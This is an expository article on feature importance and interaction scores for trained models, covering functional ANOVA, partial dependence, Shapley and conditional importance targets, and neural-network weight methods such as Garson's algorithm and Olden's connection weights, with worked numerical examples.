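# Feature importance and feature interaction scores for trained models, from Olden's connection weights to Shapley interactions

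## What importance and interaction mean for a trained model

Feature importance scores and feature interaction scores are numbers that summarise how a trained machine-learning model turns inputs into predictions. A feature is one input variable, such as the age of a car in a model of insurance claims or the amino acid at one position of a viral protein in a model of resistance to an antibody. Each feature gets one importance score. An interaction score is given to a pair of features, or sometimes a larger group, and measures how far the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In linear regression, the coefficients more or less serve as these scores. Random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks have no such short list of coefficients, so researchers have proposed many scores for them.

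Importance scores for the same model often disagree. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) train a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from weather and calendar data and compute two common importance scores. Both scores place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six features, but in different orders. Poor estimation can cause such disagreement, but more often the scores measure different quantities, so the definitions have to come before the methods.

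### The fitted model as a function

A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a fitted model, which is a function f that maps feature values to a prediction. A post hoc explanation starts after training. The analyst may feed inputs to f or look at its parameters, but does not change f.

One small function will serve as the running example:

f = 2·x1 + x2·x3

The three features are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). This function is a useful example because we can work out by hand what each score should be, and because it contains one feature that acts alone and two that act only together.

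A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole data distribution, and a local score describes one prediction. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define both for a linear term. The global importance is the absolute value of the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation. The local importance replaces the standard deviation with the feature's distance from its mean at the given point. If x1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the term 2·x1 has a global importance of 2. Its local importance is 1 at x1 = 0.5 and 6 at x1 = 3. The global importance is the root-mean-square of the local importances over the distribution.

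The role of x2 is easier to misread, because a small change in x2 moves the prediction in proportion to x3, so the derivative of f with respect to x2 is zero wherever x3 = 0. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three ways a function can ignore a feature: its derivative is zero at a point, it does not vary with the feature in a neighbourhood of that point, or it does not vary with the feature anywhere. At x3 = 0 only the weakest condition, the zero derivative, holds for x2, since every neighbourhood contains points where x3 is not zero, and so a local score of zero does not justify dropping the feature.

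### Main effects and interactions

A main effect is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce. There is a simple test. Write the joint effect of two features as a surface F(x1, x2); the features do not interact if some constant c and some functions a and b satisfy

F(x1, x2) = c + a(x1) + b(x2)

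*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates the test with two tables that differ in a single cell. In both, feature A has three levels and feature B has two.

| | Additive, B = 0 | Additive, B = 1 | Effect of B | Interacting, B = 0 | Interacting, B = 1 | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| A = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
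| A = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

In the additive table, the constant is 100, the levels of A contribute 0, −10 and −30, and the levels of B contribute 0 and 20. The contributions of A do not lie on a straight line, but they do not have to, because additivity is a weaker condition than linearity. In the other table, the effect of B is 20 or 60 depending on A, so no choice of constant and contributions reproduces the six numbers.

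Gao and Sun isolate the interaction by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each cell, then adding back the overall mean. The additive table becomes all zeros. With equal weights on the cells, the interacting table becomes 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and 13.3 in the third. All six residuals are nonzero although only one cell changed, because the change also shifted the row and column means. An interaction is a property of the whole surface, so it makes little sense to assign it to a single cell.

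For smooth functions, Friedman and Popescu give a version with derivatives, in which two features interact if the mixed second derivative of f, squared and averaged over the data, is greater than zero. In the running example, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere for x2 and x3 and zero for the other two pairs.

The derivative test applies to the full function, whereas Gao and Sun apply the additive test to a surface from which they have averaged out the remaining features. The two tests can therefore give different results. For f = x1·x2·x3 with the same normal features, the mixed derivative for x1 and x2 is x3, whose mean square is 1, so the pair interacts under the derivative test. Averaging over x3 gives a surface that is zero everywhere, so the pair does not interact under the additive test. Attributing the interaction to the triple rather than to any pair seems most sensible, but readers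 of published interaction scores need to know which convention was used.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two risk factors each double a claim rate, so that the four combinations have rates 1, 2, 2 and 4. The factors interact on the rate scale but not on the log scale, where their effects add. Gao and Sun use log-rates or log-odds where the model produces them, and an interaction on that scale means that the factors' effects on risk do not simply multiply.

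### Splitting a function into its terms

The additive test extends to any number of features. One can write every function of p features as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x)

with a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to one term in all the features. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) traces it to work by Sobol' in 1993, Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2004 and 2007. The last term absorbs whatever the others miss, so the sum is always exact. It is not unique without further conditions, since one could move any amount from one term to another.

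*GRANITE* (2026) sets out a standard way to fix the terms when features are independent. The constant is the average of f. The term for a group of features is the average of f over all features outside the group, minus the constant and the terms for all smaller groups within it. In the running example, the main effect of x1 is 2·x1, the pair term for x2 and x3 is x2·x3, and all other terms, including the constant and the main effects of x2 and x3, are zero.

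The variance of f splits in the same way, and *PDD-SHAP* (2022) notes that the variance of each term measures the strength of that effect. Here 2·x1 has variance 4 and x2·x3 has variance 1, which add up to the variance of f, 5. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) uses the same terms for both kinds of score, treating their values at one data point as the local interpretation and the overall size of each term as the global one.

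The decomposition has two practical limits. First, a model with p features has 2^p terms, which is 8 for three features and over a million for twenty. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, therefore restrict exact calculation to low-dimensional structures and ensembles of them. Second, if the features depend on one another, the standard terms are no longer orthogonal and the variance doesn't divide cleanly among them, as *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) points out. The sum 4 + 1 = 5 relies largely on the features being independent.

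### Partial dependence

The averaging step in the decomposition is useful by itself. The partial dependence of a model on a chosen set of features S is the average prediction when those features take given values and the others keep their distribution in the data:

F_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, describe the computation for one feature. They copy the data set, overwrite the feature's column with a single value, run the model on every row and average the predictions. Repeating this for each value of interest gives a curve. If the features are independent, the curve is the feature's main effect plus the constant.

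In the running example, fixing x1 at a gives 2·a + x2·x3, which averages to 2·a because the product of two independent features with mean zero averages to zero. The partial dependence on x1 is therefore the line 2·x1. Fixing x2 at a gives 2·x1 + a·x3, which averages to zero for every a, so the curve for x2 is flat. By symmetry, the curve for x3 is flat too. Fixing x2 at a and x3 at b gives 2·x1 + a·b, which averages to a·b, so the joint partial dependence of the pair is x2·x3. This surface fails the additive test because it is not zero everywhere, while the curves for x2 and x3 sum to zero.

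In a finite sample, the curve for x2 is a line whose slope is the sample mean of x3. With 100 rows, that slope will typically be around 0.1 or −0.1, so the line would look flat on a plot. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that a feature with a flat curve is likely to be less important. That is often a fair guess, but it is badly wrong for x2, because raising x2 by one unit changes each prediction by x3. This raises the predictions for half the data and lowers them for the other half, so the changes nearly cancel in the average.

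### What a model uses and what a feature is worth

The discussion so far has covered only the model f, but an analyst who asks how important a feature is may want to learn about either the model or the phenomenon it predicts. A court reviewing a risk score for reoffending wants to know whether that particular score depends on race. A biologist studying antibody resistance is interested in the model only as a way to find out which positions on the virus carry information about resistance.

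Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, address the first of these aims and deliberately use the term "model reliance" instead of "importance". For a fixed model, they calculate the expected error when a feature's values come from unrelated cases, then divide it by the ordinary expected error. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on it. They stress that many models can predict almost equally well using different features, so a reliance figure for one model may not apply to the others.

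*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses when the feature is unavailable. This population importance is a property of the data-generating distribution, not of any one model. The motivation for this definition is that a highly predictive feature may look unimportant merely because one algorithm hardly uses it.

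In the running example, the outcome is Y = 2·x1 + x2·x3 plus independent noise. A linear regression fitted to plenty of data will be close to 2·x1, so it will place almost no reliance on x2, even though a predictor that knows x2 as well as the other features can predict Y better than one that does not. A model can just as easily rely on an irrelevant column, whose population importance is zero, because it has memorised noise in that column.

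Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call the two kinds extrinsic and intrinsic, and count weight-based scores for neural networks as extrinsic. They also derive the gap between the two when an analyst measures extrinsic importance by comparing models fitted with and without a feature. Under squared error, extrinsic importance minus intrinsic importance equals the excess error of the model without the feature minus the excess error of the full model, where excess error is the mean squared distance from the best possible predictor on the same features. In the regression above, the full model misses x2·x3 and so has an excess error of 1. The model without x2 has none, because 2·x1 is already the best prediction available from x1 and x3. The extrinsic importance of x2 is therefore 1 too low. If both models approach their best possible predictors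 fast enough as the data grow, the gap closes, and this is the condition under which one may read a fitted model's importance as a fact about the population.

### Four population targets

Even with the best possible predictor in hand, there are several ways to say what a feature is worth. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish four. Three of them start from a value function v(S), a rule that says what a subset S of the features is worth when the others are withheld. Here it is the drop in expected squared error between the best constant prediction and the best prediction from the features in S. This drop equals an amount of explained variance:

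v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S])

In the running example with added noise, x1 alone is worth 4, while x2 alone and x3 alone are each worth 0. Together, x2 and x3 are worth 1. Adding only x2 or only x3 to x1 leaves the total at 4, and all three features together are worth 5.

Structural importance is a yes-or-no property, which a feature has if the best predictor cannot be written without it. Marginal importance is the predictive value of the feature on its own. Conditional importance is what the feature adds once all the others are known. Shapley importance divides the features' joint predictive value among them by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be added.

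| Target | Formula for feature j | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 if no function of the other features equals f, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | v(j) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | v(all) − v(all but j) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | average over orders of v(earlier features and j) − v(earlier features) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value of x2 is 1/2, because x2 adds 1 in the half of all orders where x3 comes before it and nothing in the other half. Only the Shapley values sum to the total of 5. The marginal values sum to 4 because they leave out the interaction, and the conditional values sum to 6 because they count it twice, once for each feature whose removal would eliminate it.

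All three graded targets rank x1 first here only because of the coefficients. For f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, with the features still independent, the marginal values are 1, 0, 0, the conditional values are 1, 4, 4 and the Shapley values are 1, 2, 2, so the conditional and Shapley values now rank x1 last. Ewald and colleagues give the extreme case, in which two fair coins determine an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Knowing the result of one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, which depends on both.

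The right target depends on the user's goal. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend marginal importance for screening and for judging a cheap measurement on its own, and conditional importance for deciding whether an additional measurement is worth its cost. In the running example, a firm that could afford only one sensor should not buy the one for x2, but a firm that already owned all three would be worse off if it switched that sensor off.

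Researchers disagree about the Shapley target. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a minimal requirement: a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature carries no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. Shapley importance violates this because it can credit a feature that is merely correlated with a useful one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply, in effect, that such credit is not an error if the aim is to divide shared information. The requirement looks compelling for choosing which features to keep, but much less so for dividing credit. Raskutti and colleagues decline to call any definition universally correct, and ask analysts to compare methods only when they target the same notion of irrelevance.

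### Neither kind of importance is a causal effect

Model reliance describes a function and population importance describes prediction, so neither measures the effect of changing a feature in the world. A barometer reading helps predict storms, so a good model will rely on it and its population importance may be large, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Raskutti and colleagues separately define a feature as causally irrelevant if the distribution of the outcome stays the same whatever value an intervention sets the feature to. The figures 4, 1 and 1 provide no evidence about whether x1, x2 and x3 are causally irrelevant.

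*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the mistake as common in applied work and lists claims from published papers that standard scores do not support. One is that a feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon because its score is higher. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. This second claim is only about the model, but it is still wrong. In the running example, raising x2 by one unit changes the prediction by x3, which can be any number, positive or negative.

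*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the same warning for models fitted to observational data, but adds that a list of features with large effects on the model can still guide follow-up studies of cause. *FADO* (2026) introduces a method for ranking features by the estimated effect of intervening on them, and reports that these rankings differ qualitatively from those of predictive scores. An ordinary score can be read causally only if the model is close to the true conditional expectation and the analyst supplies a correct causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) from outside the model.

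## Importance from network weights: Garson's algorithm and Olden's connection weights

In a neural network, each feature has many weights instead of a single coefficient, and its influence passes through further weights before it reaches the prediction. Garson's algorithm, which G. David Garson published in 1991, condenses these weights into one number per feature. So does the connection-weight score, which the ecologist Julian Olden and his colleagues proposed in the early 2000s. Both scores are global and need no data or retraining. At best, they describe how much the model relies on each feature.

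### A network with one hidden layer

In the simplest case the features feed a layer of hidden units, and the hidden units feed the output. Each hidden unit h multiplies every feature by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed curve g, the activation function:

z(h) = g(b(h) + Σᵢ w(i,h)·xᵢ)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus another bias:

f(x) = c + Σₕ v(h)·z(h)

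w(i,h) is the weight from feature i to hidden unit h, and v(h) is the weight from that unit to the output. *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) sets g to the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and also applies it to the output. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021) uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for g, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

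Even small networks have many weights. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes forecast radon levels in an underground physics laboratory in the Pyrenees from the previous 12 weekly values. Their best network has 55 hidden units, and so 660 input weights and 55 output weights. Drawing a network with thicker lines for larger weights helps little except for the simplest models, according to *Variable importance in neural networks* on the blog R is my friend.

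Ecologists particularly needed something shorter. By the early 2000s they were increasingly using neural networks as a statistical tool, but *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) reports that the networks had a reputation as black boxes that explained little about the variables. Ecologists often care more about the variables than about the forecast. In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, Watts and Worner (2006) had 135 climate variables for 459 regions and wanted to know which were associated with the establishment of four insect species, after conventional statistical models of the same data had failed. Hydrologists also worried that a network might fit well because of spurious correlations. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*,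 Kingston, Maier and Lambert wanted to compare what a network had learned with what they knew of the physical process, and the weights were the obvious thing to examine.

### Garson's algorithm and its two forms

Garson's algorithm works with absolute values throughout. For each hidden unit, the analyst adds up the absolute input weights and works out the share that belongs to each feature:

s(i,h) = |w(i,h)| / Σₖ |w(k,h)|

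The next step multiplies each share by the absolute output weight of the hidden unit, and the products are then summed over hidden units. Dividing by the total over all features makes the results sum to 1. Since the shares within a hidden unit also sum to 1, that total is just the sum of the absolute output weights, and the whole procedure reduces to

G(i) = Σₕ |v(h)|·s(i,h) / Σₕ |v(h)|

This is a weighted average of the feature's shares, in which hidden units with large output weights count for more. We call it the weighted form.

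Many descriptions give the steps in a different order. They multiply the input weight by the output weight first, and only then divide by the sum over features within the hidden unit:

|w(i,h)|·|v(h)| / Σₖ |w(k,h)|·|v(h)| = s(i,h)

The output weight is a factor of every term in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. After the last step, G(i) is the plain average of the shares over hidden units, which is the unweighted form. The cancellation is easy to miss because the steps include multiplying by the output weights.

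The garson function in the R package NeuralNetTools, which Beck describes in *NeuralNetTools*, shows how the output weights cancel. Its code, printed with the package's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, stores the weights in a table with one row per hidden unit and one column per feature. It multiplies the absolute entries of each row by the absolute output weight of that row's hidden unit, then divides each row by its sum, which cancels the output weight. It then adds up each column and divides by the total, which always equals the number of hidden units. The output weights therefore don't affect the result, unless one is exactly zero, in which case the code divides zero by zero.

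The difference matters when a hidden unit's output weight is close to zero. Such a unit has almost no influence on the prediction, yet in the unweighted form its shares count as much as those of any other unit.

### Which form Garson gave

The weighted form is most likely Garson's own. Mak and Blanning cite his 1991 article directly and print his measure with the output weight in the numerator and only input weights in the inner denominator, so the output weight does not cancel. They also remark that his method places more emphasis on the weights from the hidden layer to the output than a rival measure does, which would make little sense if those weights had no effect. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the same equation and calls it the Garson equation.

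The unweighted form seems to come from later descriptions. Kingston and colleagues use it, as do Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, who explain in a footnote that Garson's original article is not available and that they took the details from a 1995 paper by A. T. C. Goh and from Olden, Joy and Death. The NeuralNetTools documentation also cites the appendix of Goh's paper for a fuller account. These references suggest Goh as the probable source of the reordered steps but don't prove it.

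Later papers have added to the confusion. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* prints Garson's algorithm in an unweighted form, without the output weights. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* reverses the history, criticising the "original" algorithm for leaving out the output weights and crediting a "modified" one with including them. Mak and Blanning's account deserves more trust, because they wrote only seven years after Garson and reproduce his formula. The formula in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* divides a sum of absolute weights by a sum of squared weights, which matches neither the weighted nor the unweighted form. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes Garson's algorithm as a product of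 matrices of absolute weights, without calculating each input's share within a hidden unit.

A reader who finds "Garson importance" in a paper therefore can't tell what the numbers are without seeing the formula or knowing the software.

### Olden's connection weights

Olden's score drops both the absolute values and the normalisation. For feature i it is

C(i) = Σₕ w(i,h)·v(h)

Each term in the sum is the product of the two weights on one path from the feature through a hidden unit to the output. If the weights have the same sign, the product is positive and the path raises the prediction as the feature increases; if they have opposite signs, the path lowers it. Positive and negative terms can cancel when they are added.

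A network with identity activation shows why cancellation is desirable. Its two hidden units compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and both output weights are 1. The output is 2·x1, the part of the running example that a linear model can capture, so x2 has no effect. The connection-weight method correctly gives x1 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Either form of Garson's algorithm gives each feature a share of 0.5, because the two features have weights of equal size within each hidden unit.

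In any such linear network, C(i) is exactly the regression coefficient of feature i. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* therefore pairs the connection-weight score with the coefficients of a linear method, and Garson's algorithm with a separate, unsigned measure of importance. In a nonlinear network, C(i) is only analogous to a coefficient, because its formula omits the biases and the activation function. Mak and Blanning had already criticized Garson's algorithm and an earlier measure by Yoon and colleagues for this omission. They proposed including the average slope of each hidden unit, which makes the score an approximate partial derivative.

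Yoon and colleagues' measure has the same signed sum in its numerator, divided by a total over all features, so the main idea of the connection-weight score predates the name. Mak and Blanning computed both this measure and Garson's for a network they trained on 36 MBA students' judgements about whether a firm should launch a new product. Both measures ranked the firm's market position first among seven variables, but Garson's algorithm ranked the firm's financial strength second, while the signed measure ranked the cost of market development second. Mak and Blanning attribute this difference to how Garson's algorithm normalises. Cancellation probably contributed too. In their breakdown by hidden unit, financial strength counts strongly against a launch through one unit and strongly in favour through another. These contributions offset each other in a signed sum, whereas Garson's algorithm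 adds their absolute values.

Something similar may explain why, in the radon forecasts, the connection-weight score falls off faster than Garson's for older weeks, though both scores give the most recent week the highest importance. If an old week's weights are mostly noise, their signs are close to random and the products tend to cancel. Garson's algorithm uses absolute values, which can't cancel, so the week would keep a share of the importance, about 1/12 if all 12 features have weights of similar size. The true importance of each week is unknown, so the comparison can't show which score is better.

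### Units, and why scores from different models are not comparable

The connection-weight score has no fixed range. According to NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, the values are in units of the summed weight products, only their relative sign and size within one model are meaningful, and they should not be compared between models.

Part of the reason is the scale of the features. If an analyst records a distance in kilometres instead of metres, the numbers shrink by a factor of 1,000, and the weights on that feature must be 1,000 times as large to give the same function. The score grows by the same factor, and Garson's shares change too, although the model behaves the same. It therefore makes sense to bring all features to a common scale before training, even for comparisons within one model.

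The connection-weight score also leaves out the activation function, so networks with the same score can predict very differently. Suppose g is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and compare two networks with one feature, one hidden unit and no biases. The network with w = 0.1 and v = 10 predicts almost exactly 1 at x = 1, while the network with w = 10 and v = 0.1 can never predict more than 0.1. Both have a score of 1. Hidden units inside a single network can differ in the same way, so comparing features within a model, which the documentation permits, can also mislead.

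### A worked example

The documentation of both NeuralNetTools functions uses the same small network, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It lists nine weights, with the bias first in each group:

| | Bias | Weight from X1 | Weight from X2 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Hidden unit B | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

The remaining number, 0.56, is the output bias. The weights come from the documentation, and all the scores below are hand calculations from them.

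The connection-weight scores are

C(X1) = 1.49·(−0.52) + (−0.19)·0.81 = −0.775 − 0.154 = −0.929

C(X2) = 0.16·(−0.52) + (−0.16)·0.81 = −0.083 − 0.130 = −0.213

In Garson's algorithm, the absolute input weights of unit A sum to 1.65, so X1's share is 1.49/1.65 = 0.903 and X2's is 0.097. In unit B they sum to 0.35, and the shares are 0.543 for X1 and 0.457 for X2. The package uses the unweighted form, which averages the shares across the two units and gives X1 (0.903 + 0.543)/2 = 0.72. The weighted form gives X1 (0.52·0.903 + 0.81·0.543)/1.33 = 0.68. For comparison, the last row of the next table shows absolute path products scaled to sum to 1, without computing shares within hidden units.

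| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | −0.929 | −0.213 |
| Garson, unweighted (NeuralNetTools) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Garson, weighted | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Absolute path products | 0.81 | 0.19 |

All four path products are negative, so nothing cancels in this network, and the connection weights have the same proportions as the absolute path products. The gap between 0.81 and 0.68 comes entirely from converting each hidden unit's input weights into shares, which removes the information that unit A has much larger input weights than unit B.

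The two Garson forms give similar shares here because the output weights, 0.52 and 0.81, are similar in size. If unit B's output weight were 0.01 instead, the weighted form would give X1 a share of 0.90, while the unweighted form would still give 0.72.

When the hidden units are ReLUs, the weighted form can give different shares for two networks that compute the same function, which a score of model reliance should not do. Multiplying all of a ReLU's input weights and its bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, along with the connection-weight scores and the unweighted shares. But doing this to unit A lowers the weighted share of X1 from 0.68 to 0.56. So although the weighted form is probably what Garson intended, it isn't clearly the better formula for modern networks.

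None of the scores uses unit A's bias of 13.12. If the hidden units are logistic, this bias puts unit A on the flat top of its curve, where it barely responds to inputs of ordinary size. With both inputs at zero, its slope is about 0.000002, against 0.25 for unit B. Nearly all of the network's response then comes through unit B, and the prediction changes by about −0.038 per unit of X1 and −0.032 per unit of X2. The two inputs matter almost equally, yet the connection-weight score for X1 is more than four times that for X2. The weights are from a documentation example and may not come from any real problem, but large biases are not unusual in trained networks.

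### Several hidden layers

The connection-weight formula extends easily to deeper networks. *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (2020) defines a feature's importance as a sum over every path from the feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The number of paths grows quickly as layers are added. One NeuralNetTools example has three hidden layers with 5, 7 and 6 units, which makes 5·7·6 = 210 paths per feature.

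There is no need to list them. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives the score layer by layer, starting at the output and working back:

R(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j)·R(j)

where i is a unit in one layer and j runs over the units in the next layer up. Written with matrices, the vector of scores is

C = W₁·W₂·…·W_L·v

with one matrix per hidden layer and v for the output weights.

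Suppose a network has two hidden layers, with units A and B in the first and D and E in the second. The output weights of D and E are 1 and −1. A's weights to D and E are 1 and 2, and B's are 3 and 1. Then A scores 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1, and B scores 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2. A feature with weights 1 to A and −1 to B scores 1·(−1) + (−1)·2 = −3. Multiplying the weights along each of the four paths from the feature to the output gives 1, −2, −3 and 1, which also add up to −3.

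For a network with several outputs, the same calculation gives each output its own set of scores. NeuralNetTools also handles skip connections, which run straight from a feature to the output, by adding their weights to the sum. Its documentation advises caution because the original method did not cover them. The package's Garson function accepts only one hidden layer and one output. The innsight paper also suggests a local version, in which the analyst multiplies each global score by the feature's value at the point of interest.

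Extending the formula to more layers does not make it more accurate. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that the weight-based measures date from networks with one hidden layer and are unlikely to work well in deeper ones, because the outgoing weights of an inactive unit no longer reflect its importance. Each additional layer adds units that may be inactive, but the matrix product still counts the paths through them.

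This also limits what we can infer from the sign. *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery* (2020), which uses the multilayer score, takes a negative value to mean that the output falls as the input rises. That holds for linear networks but not always for nonlinear ones. In the worked example, if the output weight of unit B were −0.81 instead of 0.81, the score of X1 would be −0.775 + 0.154 = −0.621, but with logistic hidden units the prediction would rise with X1, because only unit B responds.

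### The randomisation test

A score of −0.213 may be small or large, depending on what the same network would produce from noise. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the “black box”*, proposed a randomisation test to decide this. Kingston and colleagues describe it as a way to find connections whose weights do not significantly influence the output, so that the analyst can remove them, and they set out their own variation step by step:

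1. Train a network on the original data. Record the product of weights on each path, the summed connection-weight score of each feature, and a Garson-style importance for each hidden unit.
2. Shuffle the response among the cases, which breaks any link between the features and the response.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record the same quantities.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times, which gives a null distribution for each quantity.
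5. Keep a feature if its original score is greater than 95% of its scores from shuffled data. Apply the same rule to the hidden units, remove whatever fails, and start again with the smaller network until everything that remains is significant.

The rule in step 5 doesn't work for signed scores as written, because an important feature with a strongly negative score would never exceed 95% of the null values. Kingston and colleagues keep features with negative scores, so they must have compared magnitudes or looked at both tails of the null distribution.

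Individual paths are also hard to compare across networks because the labels of hidden units are arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so the path through "unit A" in one trained network need not correspond to the path through "unit A" in the next. Starting every network from the same initial weights helps, because the null distribution then shows where each path ends up when training on noise begins from that common point. Kingston and colleagues specify random initial weights for the original network but not whether the later ones reuse them. This matters less for the summed scores, since adding over all hidden units makes the labels irrelevant.

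They tried the procedure on an artificial time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

x(t) = 0.3·x(t−1) − 0.6·x(t−4) − 0.5·x(t−9) + noise

The first network had 15 lagged values as features and 5 hidden units. The procedure kept exactly the three correct lags and removed all the hidden units, which is right for a linear process. This took four rounds with a global search algorithm and seven with ordinary backpropagation, and each round requires the full set of retrainings. The final scores from the global search were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, fairly close to the true coefficients. However, without hidden units, the connection-weight score is simply the direct weight from a feature to the output, so the match is evidence that the pruning worked but little evidence about the scores in a network that needs its hidden layer.

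After one round, the network still had all 15 features and 2 hidden units. Its largest scores, both about 3.5, belonged to lags 12 and 13, which play no part in the process. Its prediction error was 0.542, slightly lower than the final network's 0.544. Repeated pruning exposed the mistake, which could not have been detected from the error or from the scores after a single round.

The test's null hypothesis is also rather broad. Shuffling the response makes every feature irrelevant at once, but the analyst usually wants to know whether one feature is irrelevant when others are not. A network trained on real signal may well develop larger weights everywhere than one trained on noise, so an irrelevant feature could pass the test. Irrelevant features can also pass by chance: with 12 irrelevant lags and a 5% threshold, an average of 0.6 would pass per round even if the null distribution were exactly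 right.

Watts and Worner tested whether their ranking of climate variables helps a network to learn. For each insect species, they trained 1,000 networks on random draws of the data, calculated each variable's contribution by Olden and Jackson's method, and averaged the contributions over the networks. They then retrained with only the top-ranked variables and compared the accuracy with that of networks given the same number of randomly chosen variables. Networks given the top-ranked variables were significantly more accurate in all 36 comparisons, which covered nine subset sizes for each of four species. However, importance was spread over many variables, and it took between 31 and 35 of the 135 to reach half of the total absolute contribution. Watts and Worner measured accuracy on the training data because they were interested in how the variables affected learning, so their comparison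 does not show how much the selected variables would help in regions that the networks had not seen.

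## How well connection weights recover true importance

Testing an importance score requires cases where the true importance of each feature is known. Ecologists disagreed about how to build such cases, and three comparisons of scores for neural networks, from 2003, 2004 and 2015, each favoured a different method.

### The comparisons of 2003, 2004 and 2015

In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on one real data set in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*. Their network predicted the density of brown trout redds (nests dug in gravel) from habitat characteristics. One method was a simplified form of Garson's algorithm. The others took derivatives of the output, varied the inputs, or added and removed inputs one at a time. Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives because they gave the most complete results. They found that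 Garson's algorithm sorted the inputs well but lacked stability, and they placed the classical stepwise procedures last. Because the true importance of each habitat characteristic is unknown, they could compare the methods' completeness and stability but not their accuracy.

Olden and colleagues made this objection a year later. They simulated data from relations they had chosen themselves, so they knew the true ranking of the predictors. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the most common method in ecology at the time, came last. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the predictors correctly, while the other methods identified the first few at best.

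The 0.92 measures agreement between rankings, not whether a feature with twice the score matters twice as much. The figure also depends on the relations that Olden and colleagues simulated. In *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models* (2016), Maier, Humphrey and colleagues suspect that such comparisons favour particular methods, depending on how nonlinear the data are and how strongly the inputs interact or depend on one another. Linear relations would especially favour connection weights, for reasons derived in the next subsection. They would also hide the differences between possible targets. If the outcome is a weighted sum of independent standard normal features, the marginal, conditional and Shapley importance of a feature all equal its squared coefficient.

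Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most existing comparisons shared methodological shortcomings. He ran a simulation designed to avoid them and found Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in every sample. He was measuring each input's unique contribution to a nonlinear regression function. A signed score can badly understate that contribution if the effect changes direction, so the 2004 and 2015 results may both be correct for their own data. If so, neither the 0.92 accuracy of connection weights nor Fischer's result in favor of Garson's algorithm can be generalized to all data.

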